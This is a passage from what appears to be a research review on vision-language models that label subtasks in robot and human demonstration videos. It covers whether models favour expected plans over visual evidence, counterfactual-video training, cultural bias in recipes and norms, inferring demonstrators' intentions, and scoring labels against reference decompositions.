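The remedy depends on whether the encoder captured the evidence. If it did, a change to the language model could in principle recover that evidence, for example by making the later layers give more weight to the images or by training the model to favour what is visible over what usually happens. Otherwise, no change to the language model can help, and the system needs an encoder that compares frames better or, in a labelling pipeline, more frames. In the extreme case, a rinse falls between two sampled frames and never reaches the encoder.

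The probes can detect only linearly encoded information, so the later layers might still encode the direction of time in another form. At the encoder, the probes take a series of numbers covering the whole clip, but in the language model they take only a single position, so the fairest comparison is between layers 9 and 18. The researchers probed only one small model, and detecting whether a video runs backwards is different from identifying the order of its steps.

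For the order questions, the researchers tested the same model differently, by replacing a real video with random noise and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.98 for an open question such as "What is happening in this video?" but only 0.10 for a question that listed the steps of a recipe as answer options, so the model's answer to the second question was almost the same with noise as with the real video.

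This result is worrying for plan-first labelling, which also gives a model a video and a list of expected steps. But some of the drop may come from the question format. Four lettered options leave few sensible choices for the next word, so the probabilities can change less, whatever the video contains.

### Training on altered videos

If models rely on what they expect rather than what the video shows, training can penalise them for it. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) generates videos for this purpose. Its pipeline takes one frame from a real video and has a language model propose several actions that could plausibly follow. An image editor and a video generator then produce a clip of about three seconds for each action. The clips share the same room, person and objects, so a model can't infer the action from the setting. For questions about order, the pipeline joins several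 clips in different sequences.

From these clips they built about 26,000 training examples. Some pair a video with a right and a wrong answer. Others pair an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ with a video that supports it, $V^+$, and one that doesn't, $V^-$. For the latter, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(V^+, A) - r(V^-, A)\,]\big), \qquad r(V, A) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid V, Q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid V, Q)},$$

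where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences count. If both models ignore the video, the two $r$ terms are equal and the penalty stays at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The model can reduce it only by making its answer depend on which video it receives.

On new clips from the same pipeline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B put a list of actions in the correct order 16.5% of the time before training and 43.8% after. InternVL3-9B improved from 13.2% to 61.3%. Most of the gain came from the paired answers, which alone brought the two models to 37.1% and 56.4%. Ordinary training on captions of real videos had almost no effect.

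Some of this carried over to a separate benchmark, VidHalluc, where Qwen rose from 82.7% to 90.5% and InternVL from 39.3% to 88.8% on questions about temporal sequence. But the main results come from short synthetic clips joined together. Poppi and colleagues note that traces of the video generator may give models a shortcut, and they don't test long recordings in which one step depends on another several minutes earlier, as serving tea depends on whether the first infusion was discarded.

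Other researchers have changed the vision encoder's training. In *What Changed and What Could Have Changed?*, Kung, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) had a language model write false summaries of Ego4D videos, with key actions missing or out of order, and trained the video system to distinguish them from the true summary. This encourages the encoder to capture differences that a labeller needs. But the language model selects the "key" actions, so the false summaries may never leave out an action that it treats as unimportant.

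How altered videos are combined with normal ones also affects what a model learns. In *Taming Hallucinations*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) edited real videos to show something impossible or out of place, such as an object vanishing, then asked the same question about both versions. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 92.5% of the real videos, 80.3% of the edited ones, and both videos in 74.3% of the pairs.

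Training on such pairs, followed by a round of reinforcement learning, raised the paired score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.8% to 76.8%. In a separate comparison of training data, the score fell to 29.0% with real videos alone and to 13.1% with edited videos alone, but rose to 70.6% with both. A model trained only on edited videos probably learns to expect strange events instead of ordinary ones.

Similarly, if a tea-labelling model missed rinses and a group tried to correct this by training it only on videos of people who rinse, the model might start labelling a rinse in every video. Following the approach of Huang and colleagues, the group could use pairs of recordings with the same pot, table and instruction, one with a rinse and one without, and count a pair as correct only if the model labels both recordings correctly.

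## Whether the expected plan is a culturally typical one

Calling a step in a task "usual" can mean that it is frequent in a model's training data, frequent among people in general, or customary in one culture. The rinse in gongfu tea, for example, is customary but not frequent, even in China. How often the rinse appears in a given VLM's training data is generally unknown, because developers rarely publish that data.

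For a single step, let $q_c$ be the share of people in culture $c$ who include it, $p_c$ that culture's share of the world's population, and $w_c$ its share of the training data. The step's frequency among people and its frequency in the data are then

$$F_{\text{people}} = \sum_c p_c \, q_c, \qquad F_{\text{data}} = \sum_c w_c \, q_c,$$

and $q_c$ alone measures how customary the step is in culture $c$. This assumes that the data from each culture reflect what people there normally do, which is doubtful, since people are probably more likely to film a festive meal than a weekday one.

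Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people in culture A include a step and 5% of everyone else does. Culture A has 30% of the world's people but supplies only 5% of the training data. The step is then included by 27.5% of people worldwide and appears in about 9% of the training data. Both figures are below 50%, so if the frames that show the step are ambiguous, a labeller that returns the more likely version will leave it out at either frequency. Rebalancing the data to match the world's population therefore wouldn't help demonstrators from culture A. The labeller would also need some sign that the person follows A's customs, and would have to assign that a probability above 60% before including the step became the better guess.

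Researchers would need different evidence for each sense of "culturally typical". To show that a model's plan follows its training data, they would have to count how often the steps appear in that data, or change the data and retrain the model. To show that the plan matches what people generally do, they would need recordings from a representative sample of households, which uploaded videos don't provide. To link the plan to one culture, they would need recordings of many people from at least two cultures doing the same task, so that they could separate customs from personal habits.

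### Twelve ways to cook biryani

The closest direct test uses videos of biryani, a layered rice dish that varies across India. Rishi, Farzana S and colleagues (2025) collected 120 YouTube videos, ten for each of 12 regional styles, for *How Does India Cook Biryani?*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICVGIP. In one Hyderabadi version, the cook layers raw marinated meat with the rice, while a Lucknow cook uses precooked meat. Kolkata biryani includes potatoes and eggs.

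GPT-4 wrote a template recipe for each style, which the researchers used as a standard list of steps. They checked the templates by hand for consistency and usability, but describe them as a framework for finding steps, not as authentic recipes. So even if a video matches its template, the cook may not have followed local custom. The researchers also don't report how well each template fits the ten videos of its style, which would have tested whether GPT-4's version of, say, Ambur biryani resembles what those cooks do.

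The templates come in only at the end of the labelling:

1. InternVL receives frames from each ten-second clip, without sound, and lists the ingredients, utensils and actions.
2. Software groups similar phrases, which reduces 10,481 distinct action labels to 2,187, and merges consecutive clips that show the same action.
3. Another VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checks whether each labelled action is visible, and confirms about 78% of them.
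4. Software compares the wording of each clip's actions with the template and assigns the clip to the most similar step.

The matching can hide an unexpected action even after InternVL has described it. If a template had no step for frying potatoes, a clip of someone frying them might be matched to "fry the onions", unless an earlier keyword filter removed it.

The descriptions can also be wrong before any template is involved. One summary that the researchers print, which Gemini 2.0 Flash assembled from clip descriptions, mentions "thin orange cheese shreds" and, later, noodles. Neither is a likely ingredient of biryani. (Calling them mistakes relies on a script for biryani, too.)

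### Differences that the model did not report

To compare the styles, Rishi and colleagues paired clips that show the same action, such as adding ginger-garlic paste. They used Qwen2.5, a language model, to generate two or three ways the action might vary. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick the two frames that best fitted each stage of the action. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge which video showed more of each proposed difference, for example which cook used more paste. Gemini found at least one difference in 33.2% of comparisons.

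This procedure only compares clips of the same action, so it misses some of the differences that matter most in a plan, such as steps that only one style includes and changes in the order of steps. The 33.2% also mixes regional customs with personal habits. Two cooks from the same town may use different amounts of paste, and the paper gives no separate rate for pairs within one style.

Four or five annotators then reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons. They agreed with 67.5% of the differences Gemini reported, but only 45.7% of its "no difference" answers.

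These percentages refer to individual proposed differences, and Gemini reported about 19% of those. If the reviewed sample is representative, the share of proposed differences that really existed is about

$$0.19 \times 0.675 + 0.81 \times 0.543 \approx 0.57.$$

Gemini correctly reported about 0.13 of that 0.57, or less than a quarter of the real differences. Overall, its verdicts were right about half the time, and answering "different" every time would have been right slightly more often.

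The result suggests that a VLM can make regional cooking look more uniform than it is. Rishi and colleagues suspect that the model had little exposure to Indian cooking during training, which made its judgments too cautious. But they also told Gemini in the prompt to choose "similar" if it wasn't confident or if the difference was very minor, whereas the annotators may have counted minor differences. Two frames per stage may also be too few to show how much paste went into the pot.

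Running the same pipeline on pairs of Italian or American cooking videos would help separate these explanations. If the "no difference" verdicts were wrong just as often on those videos, the likely cause would be the prompt or the frames, not unfamiliarity with Indian food.

### Recognising a regional style from images

A labeller that knows the customs of several regions still has to recognise which of them a demonstrator is following. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalMenuBench*, tested a similar ability with 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe website, each with photographs of the cooking steps. Their standard questions include matching a dish to its ingredients or instructions. Others ask which of four Chinese regional cuisines a dish belongs to. Random guessing scores 25% on both kinds. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models:

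| | Standard questions | Region, from the finished dish | Region, from the cooking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 96.2 | 60.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.1 | 51.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7 | 44.4 | 42.3 |

With both kinds of image combined, the best of the eight models tested reached 56.1%. People also found these questions hard: they often disagreed, and their majority answer was right 69.0% of the time. The 13-point gap between people and the best model is therefore a better measure of what the models lack than the 40-point drop from the standard questions. The last column is the most relevant to robot labelling, because the images there also show work in progress. Seven of the eight models did worse with the cooking steps than with the finished dish.

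The models' accuracy depended heavily on how distinctive the food looked. They averaged 78.4% on Sichuan dishes, with their red chilli oil, but 18.8% on Anhui dishes. When they were wrong, they picked a related cuisine about as often as random guessing would.

The models did better with only the name of the dish than with the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 68.8%, up 17.5 points, and GPT-5 scored 69.8%, up 11.6 points. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because a name identifies the dish and a photograph may not. Still, the result suggests that naming the task could be an easy way to improve robot labelling. The instruction "make gongfu tea" might help a model recall the rinse when a picture of the pot and cups does not.

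Scores on video tests also vary by culture, but not simply between the West and everywhere else. In *VideoVista-CulturalLingo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 62.3% of questions about Chinese culture, 64.8% about American culture and 77.6% about European culture. The American score is much closer to the Chinese score than to the European one, though the three sets of questions may not be equally difficult.

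One example from Chen and colleagues closely resembles an imposed label. Most of the models mistook a dish from Jiangxi province for stir-fried yellow beef, which is typical of neighbouring Hunan. The researchers point out that Hunan cooking is better known and that both cuisines use a lot of chilli. A model can therefore favour a dominant custom even when that custom isn't Western.

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,400 questions written by local experts about videos from 18 combinations of language and country. People answered 95.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45.1%. Gemini scored 54.2% on the British videos, 47.7% on Indian videos in English, 31.6% on those in Tamil and 28.0% on those in Telugu. The last three groups all come from India, so the language, the region or the choice of videos must also affect the scores.

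Singh and colleagues attribute about 75% of Gemini's and GPT-5's failures to misperceiving what the video shows, though they concede that some of these may be general vision problems. In six of the locales, Gemini made between 27 and 32 errors per 100 questions when locating the right moment. Its errors when locating things within the image varied far more, from 18 for Japanese videos to 67 for Tamil ones. If subtask labelling followed the same pattern, an unfamiliar culture would harm the names of subtasks more than their boundaries. GPT-5 fits this pattern less well, because its timing errors ranged from 37 to 58.

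### What models assume when nobody names a culture

Robot instructions such as "clean the kitchen" don't mention a culture. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested what four language models assume when no culture is mentioned. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people from 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing or reading a newspaper in various places.

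When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. These default ratings are better described as reflecting the models' estimates of American norms than actual American norms, because in the survey, between three and 23 other societies were closer to the default than the United States was.

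When a society was named, the models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. If so, the models would probably also do poorly on cultural differences in ordinary tasks such as rinsing a cup. However, the study covers opinions about behaviour, not the order in which people do things.

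A model that knows the local custom may still fail to notice when someone breaks it. The position paper *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that models judge stories more accurately when the characters follow local norms than when they violate them.

*See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the cultural bias in VLMs to their text training. The researchers built pairs of VLMs with the same image encoder and image training but different language models. One used Llama 2, trained mostly on English text, and the other used Baichuan2, trained on a balance of English and Chinese. They measured bias as accuracy on Western images divided by accuracy on East Asian ones, so a score of 1 means no bias. On questions about images from English-speaking countries and China, with prompts in Chinese, the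 score was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan2.

This is evidence for the first sense of "typical", since the results changed when the researchers changed the training data. But the two language models may differ in other ways, and with English prompts the only significant reduction was on a task about the emotions that paintings evoke. The labelling prompts quoted in robotics papers are mostly in English. But much of the labelling now relies on Qwen models, and Ananthram and colleagues describe an early version of these as bilingual in English and Chinese, so their defaults may not be Western.

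### How far this applies to robot recordings

Many robot demonstrations leave little room for cultural differences. *On Hand-Held Grippers and the Morphological Gap in Human Manipulation Demonstration* (2023) notes that people steered the robots for BridgeData V2, a widely used dataset, in several similar laboratories. Newer collections vary more. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, the DROID dataset emphasizes diversity of sites and operators. For *EgoVerse* (2026), several laboratories recorded people doing the same six tasks, with one to eight demonstrators per laboratory. With so few people in each place, a local custom would be hard to distinguish from one person's way of folding a shirt.

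Companies are also collecting recordings from people's homes and workplaces. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports on people who film themselves doing domestic jobs, and Devadasan (2026), in *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots*, describes similar work. If VLMs label these videos, they may be labelling demonstrations by people from the regions where Gemini did worst in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

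The task matters at least as much as the place. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman in the southern Indian city of Karur who wears a camera while packing aprons into plastic wrapping. The factory probably determines most of the steps in that job, so a labeller wouldn't need to know much about southern India to name them. In cooking, cleaning and serving food, custom has more influence over which steps people include, what order they do them in and when they consider the job finished.

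Even in those tasks, many labels depend little on culture. "Pick up the cup" describes the same action in any culture, as does "pour", one of the 18 actions on LingBot's list. Culture matters more for labels that state a purpose and for the choice of which actions count as separate steps. A model can fail to recognise an Anhui dish and still correctly label someone stirring it. Low scores on recognition tests therefore show that models lack knowledge that could help with labelling, but not that this lack has changed any step labels.

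A direct test could give the model the same video several times, changing only the country named in the prompt. Apart from the usual randomness in the model's answers, any difference in the subtasks would have to come from what the model associates with each country. People who know the customs involved could then judge which version best describes what the demonstrator did.

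## What a video shows of the demonstrator's intention

Someone who knows gongfu tea can recognise a rinse on video, but may still not know what this demonstrator was trying to achieve with it. A subtask label can describe a movement, the movement's effect on objects, or the demonstrator's intention. For the tea-maker who rinses, two of the pours differ only in the last of these:

| | First pour from the pot | Last pour from the pot |
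|---|---|---|
| Movement | Tilts the pot over the cups | Tilts the pot over the cups |
| Effect | Tea runs into the cups | Tea runs into the cups |
| Intention | Rinse the leaves and warm the cups | Give people tea to drink |

If a labeller calls the first pour "serve the tea", the label is right about the movement and the effect but wrong about the demonstrator's intention. A reviewer who checks only whether the tea ended up in the cups would accept the label.

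Later frames can help a labeller infer why someone poured tea, since people rarely serve tea and then tip it into a tray. But some differences in intention are never visible. One person may discard the first infusion to warm the cups, and another only because a grandparent always did. If both intentions are equally likely to produce the complete video, a higher frame rate can't help a labeller choose between them. The video then doesn't support a label that names one of the two purposes, even if the label is true.

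### Failed grasps, corrections and pauses

A gripper might close just beside a cup, then open, move two centimetres and close around it. The first attempt doesn't affect the cup, so a label based on effects would omit what the operator was trying to do. The retry makes it fairly clear that the operator was trying to grasp the cup both times. A failure can therefore reveal more about an intention than a clean success, where the effect and the intention are the same. FLORA's rule that labels should state the goal even for a failed attempt suits this case. But a policy trained on the miss under the plain label "pick up the cup" may learn to miss, so the label should also record the failure.

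Corrections are more ambiguous. A demonstrator might put a cup on the tray and then slide it to the left. If the cup landed in the wrong place, a robot could skip the slide and put the cup directly in its final position. If the demonstrator noticed that the pot needed room, the slide is a response to the scene, and the robot should learn when to make it.

Some effects are unintended. If the arm brushes a spoon on its way to the kettle, the label "push the spoon aside" correctly describes the movement and the effect, but a planner trained on that label would learn a step the demonstrator did not intend.

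A single recording shows what a person chose, but not whether the choice mattered to them. Suppose someone stacks a red, a blue and a green cup in that order. Someone choosing at random among the six possible orders would repeat the first one in all four of the next recordings only once in 1,296 times. Five matching recordings would therefore be good evidence against a random choice. They wouldn't rule out a habit, or a person who always takes the nearest cup first, unless the researchers also changed where the cups started.

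Other steps exist only because of the teleoperation equipment. If an operator's hand controller reaches the edge of its range, the operator freezes the arm, recentres the controller and carries on. On video this looks like a pause. If it comes just after hot water goes into the pot, a VLM could reasonably label it "wait for the tea to brew". A log from the controller could show why the operator paused, but the robot's camera images probably couldn't.

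### Passing a cup or reaching for it

Operators also tend to move slowly to avoid mistakes, and a robot doesn't always need to copy that. In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to find the parts of a demonstration that a robot can safely speed up. They justify using video by arguing that it can distinguish a robot that moves close to a cup unintentionally from one that moves towards the cup to grasp it.

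Much of the distinction between reaching for the cup and moving past it probably comes from what happens next. If the gripper closes on the cup, the approach was a reach, and if the arm carries on, it was probably moving past. An operator who meant to grasp the cup and then changed plans would look much like one who only meant to move past it.

VOLT gives Qwen3-VL-32B the whole video, a description of the task, general guidelines and a few worked examples from other tasks. The prompt also lists common subtasks, such as grasping, pouring and avoiding obstacles. The model finds the subtasks, gives a short reason for each decision and labels each segment "speed-up" or "maintain-speed". Software then removes more time steps from the "speed-up" segments, so the policy trains on a faster version of the demonstration.

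Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues show how accurate the segments are with one recording, in which the arm carries a tower of loose blocks. VOLT kept the original speed during the transfer, when a fast movement would topple the tower. A method based on the complexity of the motion sped up the whole transfer because the path is nearly straight, and a third method kept switching between the original speed and the faster one.

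The rest of the evidence comes from how well the trained robots performed. Over five tasks, VOLT's policies were on average about 2.13 times as fast as policies trained on the original recordings, with similar success rates. The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested the result on inserting a plug:

| Labels used for training | Success (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original speed) | 53.3 | 46.1 |
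| Full method | 63.3 | 19.3 |
| No worked examples | 48.3 | 19.3 |
| No examples, guidelines or reasoning | 31.7 | 18.9 |
| Full method with a smaller VLM | 46.7 | 17.9 |

The percentages are consistent with 60 trials per row, which would mean a margin of error of about 12 points either way. With that margin, the fall to 31.7% is clear, but the gap between the full method and the version without examples could be chance. Even with the simplest prompt, the VLM got the order of events right, but it ended subtasks too early, so the robot sped up while still grasping.

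These results support VOLT as a way to choose speeds. They don't test the claim about the cup, because the researchers describe no comparison between recordings of an operator reaching for a cup and recordings of the arm only passing one. The researchers also didn't ask the operators what they had intended. A robot can succeed even if the VLM misjudges the purpose of a movement, as long as the VLM picks the right speed.

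### Asking the people in the video

The obvious way to learn what a demonstrator intended is to ask them. For EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person cooking videos, *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen et al., 2018) had participants watch and narrate their own recordings. It considered the participants the most qualified labellers because they had performed the actions. In *Ego4D* (2021), by contrast, annotators described clips of other people.

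For *HD-EPIC*, a successor to EPIC-KITCHENS, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) had nine people record everything they did in their kitchens for at least three days, producing 41 hours of video. The participants then watched the videos and described what they had done, how, and, where relevant, why. They gave a reason for 11,540 of the 59,454 actions they described, or about 19%.

Some of these reasons become visible within seconds. One participant pushed a bag of potatoes along a fridge shelf to close the fridge, and a camera can record the door closing. Others can't be confirmed that way. A participant brushed onion skin off a chopping board to avoid eating it by accident, so the reason concerns something the participant hoped wouldn't happen.

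Perrett and colleagues turned the reasons into multiple-choice questions. A model receives a clip of an action and picks the best explanation from five. The correct answer is the participant's own reason. At least two of the wrong answers are reasons that participants gave for the same action on other occasions, with the rest taken from actions that share the verb if necessary. Random guessing scores 20%. The last row comes from Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning*, who built a system around a newer model:

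| System | "Why" questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no video | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2, no video | 21.8 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 32.2 |
| LongVA | 37.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2 |
| LLaVA-Video | 51.2 |
| Xu and colleagues' system, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 |

The scores without video are close to chance, so general knowledge of kitchens helps little here. This test is therefore better evidence than those in which text-only models did almost as well as models with video. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score doubled when it had the clip, so the images contain information about people's reasons. Three people who answered a sample of questions about actions, including these, were right 92.5% of the time.

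Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from context. Each question comes with a clip of only the action, and actions in the dataset last two seconds on average, so the clip often ends before the purpose becomes visible. Xu and colleagues' system can also use summaries of the full recordings, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote beforehand. They attribute some of their gains to the stronger model as well, but don't measure the two effects separately. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *EgoAdapt* that an action's intent often depends on the movement before or after it. Their system, based on the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 64.0% over the benchmark's four types of action question, close to the 65.4% average of Xu and colleagues' results on the same four.

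A subtask labeller would probably do worse than 75.4%, because it has to write the reason itself. In this test, the correct reason is always among the options, and a model can reject some of the others by the objects they mention. If the clip doesn't show a fridge, for example, "so that I can close the fridge" is unlikely to be the answer.

### Reasons given before and after the action

HD-EPIC's reference answers are what people said after watching videos of themselves. Someone who watches their own hand push a bag of potatoes may remember the reason or may infer it from the images, as a stranger would, and the narration would sound the same either way. Students in Bower and colleagues' experiments "remembered" routine actions that their texts never mentioned, and people may fill gaps in their memory of their own cooking in a similar way. Reasons inferred from the video could also inflate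 the models' scores, since a VLM should match them more easily than reasons that only the person knew.

In *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by recording intentions in advance. Fifty volunteers wore cameras during more than 100 household tasks, which produced 400 recordings of two to four minutes each. Each volunteer first stated the goal, then listed the steps, then announced every movement just before making it. Speech recognition timestamped each word, and a silence of more than two seconds started a new segment.

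In the researchers' example, a person planned to walk straight to an object, found a chair in the way, and decided to move the chair first. A later description would typically include only that the person moved the chair and walked on. This keeps the movement and its effect but leaves out the change of plan.

The researchers also compare three descriptions of someone putting a box of biscuits in a fridge. The participant said that a door was blocking the way to the kitchen and had to be opened. A description written afterwards mentions the door but not why it had to be opened. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's description omits the door but includes looking for a suitable spot in the fridge and making sure the fridge was securely shut, neither of which the participant mentioned. Both are sensible things to do at a fridge, so they may come from a generic plan. However, this is a single example that the researchers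 chose, and the participant may have done both without saying so.

Advance reports also have problems. Having to announce every movement may change how people work. Liu and colleagues also told participants to introduce at least one obstacle that wasn't in their opening plan, such as a bag in front of the fridge. A participant would then explain that the bag was in the way and had to be moved, although they had put it there for the recording. The explanation is a good training example of handling an obstacle, but it doesn't give the full reason for what the person did.

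### When a model supplies the intention

Most robot datasets contain no reports of what the demonstrator intended, so some groups have a model write the missing purpose. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) gives a VLM the instruction, the current image, a rough summary of the robot's movements and the video of what happens next, and has it write what the segment is for. The policy is also trained to predict the VLM's internal representation of the segment, without access to the future video.

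On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of a policy called GR00T-N1.7 from 64.3% to 84.7%. Most of the gain came from one task, which went from 36% to 96%, and the other three improved by about 7 points on average. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 62.0% to 68.7%.

These gains show that the targets are useful for training, but not that they match what the operators had in mind. Lee and colleagues define intent as the local objective that a behaviour should achieve under the instruction. This objective belongs to the task, so a VLM could state it correctly even if the operator had been thinking of something else. *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses "intention" in a weaker sense, for reconstructed hand motion, which this report calls a movement.

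*EgoToM* (2025) tests whether models can infer the goals and beliefs of people in Ego4D videos. No accurate descriptions of those mental states exist, so a language model generated the benchmark's questions and answers from the annotators' narrations. The goal counted as correct is therefore that language model's inference from an onlooker's description.

For *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to help write questions about people in photographs, and human reviewers checked the questions. The best model answered 93.9% correctly, but Al Nazi and colleagues warn that models may be choosing the most positive description instead of relying on the image. A model with a similar preference could favour "serve the tea" over "throw the tea away" when naming a subtask.

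Training on more detailed descriptions doesn't necessarily make a model more faithful to the video. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made a VLM's captions more detailed, but that the model could also use the setting to infer actions that the video didn't support, such as opening a drawer and taking out a bowl. A different training method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on questions about the causes of actions from 45.3% to 91.5%. The questions come from the same team's benchmark, so that figure doesn't show how often the model would agree with the people in the videos.

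### Recovering one person's habits

*Demo2Code* (Wang, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to learn how a particular person likes a task done. It gave GPT-3.5 an instruction and a written record of a demonstration. The model condensed the record into a short specification, then expanded that into a program for a robot.

One test used seven EPIC-KITCHENS videos of four people washing dishes. One person soaped everything before rinsing anything, while another soaped and rinsed each item in turn. Human annotators judged whether each program the model generated would work and whether it followed the person's habit. Five of the seven programs passed when the model had both the instruction and the demonstration. Two passed with the instruction alone, probably because those people happened to wash dishes the way the model's programs do by default, and two passed with the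 demonstration alone.

Seven videos are too few for a reliable success rate. The model also worked from notes on the state of the objects, which the researchers wrote by hand, instead of from the videos, so the researchers had already decided which details mattered. When they added more details, the number of passes fell from five to two. The model evidently had trouble separating a habit from incidental facts, and raw video contains far more of those facts for a VLM to process. The annotators also decided what each person's habit was, without any report from the people washing the dishes.

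In simulation, the researchers knew the right answer because their own programs produced the demonstrations. On three tasks that involved a preference, such as stacking all the objects in two piles, programs written from the instruction alone passed 9% of the time on average. Adding the demonstration raised this to 89%.

Other tasks in the same set had a hidden physical limit, such as a maximum height for a stack. If a demonstrator built two short stacks, the reason could be either the limit or a preference for short stacks. The difference matters if the robot later works somewhere without the limit, because only someone with that preference would still want short stacks there.

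### If the operator was told what to do

A strong objection is that someone usually tells robot operators what to do, such as make tea or put a cup on a plate. A labeller can therefore take the intention from the instruction instead of guessing it.

For short tasks, the instruction mostly gives the demonstrator's intention. If the instruction is "put the cup on the plate", it explains nearly everything in a recording of the arm picking up the cup and putting it on the plate. For longer tasks, the instruction still rules out some purposes. If the instruction was to make tea, someone who pours water through a teapot may be cleaning it, but cleaning is probably not the main goal.

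The instruction gives the overall goal but not how the operator divided the work. One person may treat the rinse as a separate step, while another may treat rinsing, refilling and brewing as a single step called "prepare the pot". The instruction also doesn't include the reason the operator poured the first infusion over the cups. Demo2Code's results suggest that these gaps matter in practice, since the instruction alone was enough for only two of the seven dishwashing videos.

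A company could close some of the gaps with a more detailed script. If the script lists "pour the first infusion over the cups, then discard it", the labeller knows the assigned steps and their order, and only needs to check that the operator followed them. But an operator who has never heard of gongfu tea may follow that instruction without knowing its purpose. In that case the operator intends to follow the script, and only its writer intends to "rinse the leaves and warm the cups". The writer's purpose is probably the more useful label for training a robot, because it indicates when the step is finished.

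Where no script exists, the best way to get the missing information is to ask the operator during the recording. In Ma and colleagues' real-robot experiments, operators already pressed a key at each subtask boundary. If operators also said a few words before each step, as the volunteers in EgoTL did, the recording would contain their own names for the steps and at least some of their reasons.

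## Checking labels against a reference decomposition

Few robot datasets contain the operator's account of the steps, so researchers usually check a labeller against a reference decomposition, a list of subtasks that they treat as correct. A high score means that the labeller's list resembles the reference in timing and wording. Whether the labels also describe what happened depends on who wrote the reference and what they based it on.

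In their 2024 experiments, Salfity and colleagues knew the intended steps because the program that moved the simulated robot arm logged each step's name, start and end. They recorded 50 runs of each of four tasks, with the objects in different positions each time, and asked GPT-4V and three other models to divide the runs into subtasks.

### How the score works

The method takes every pair of subtasks, one from the reference and one from the model's answer, that overlap in time. In one such pair, the program's subtask is "Align Cube A with Cube B", from time step 40 to 48, and GPT-4V's is "robot arm lifting cube A", from 40 to 54. The method calculates three numbers for the pair:

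1. The overlap in time, or intersection over union (IoU), is the measure that Guo and Kong used for their time intervals: $(48-40)/(54-40) = 8/14 = 0.571$.
2. The similarity of the descriptions comes from a text encoder and a cosine, as in Suzuki and colleagues' method. Here it is 0.504.
3. The weight is the shared time as a fraction of the recording, counting both end points: $(48-40+1)/62 = 0.145$.

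With $w_i$ for the weight of pair $i$ and $c_i$ for the similarity of its descriptions, the scores for the whole recording are the weighted averages

$$\tau_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, \text{IoU}_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \tau_\zeta = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Salfity and colleagues call $\tau_k$ temporal similarity and $\tau_\zeta$ semantic similarity. Both equal 1 if the lists are identical. The table shows the whole recording and two answers that GPT-4V gave using the robot's numerical data but no images. The prompt for one answer included an example from another run of the same task.

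| Time steps | The program's name | GPT-4V with an example | GPT-4V without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Move to above Cube A | the same | robot arm moving towards cube A |
| 11–23 | Move directly down to Cube A | the same | robot arm adjusting position above cube A |
| 24–25 | Grasp Cube A | the same | no separate subtask |
| 26–39 | Vertically pick up Cube A | the same | robot arm descending towards cube A |
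| 40–48 | Align Cube A with Cube B | the same | robot arm lifting cube A |
| 49–54 | Move Cube A vertically down to Cube B | Align Cube A with Cube B | robot arm lifting cube A |
| 55–58 | Release Cube A onto Cube B | the same | robot arm moving cube A towards cube B |
| 59–62 | Return Home | the same | robot arm moving cube A towards cube B |

The answer with an example scores 0.87 for time and 0.98 for meaning, although it has no subtask for lowering the cube. That stage lasts less than a tenth of the recording, and the label that covers it shares most of its words with the correct label. The published 0.98 implies that the encoder gave those two labels a similarity of roughly 0.8.

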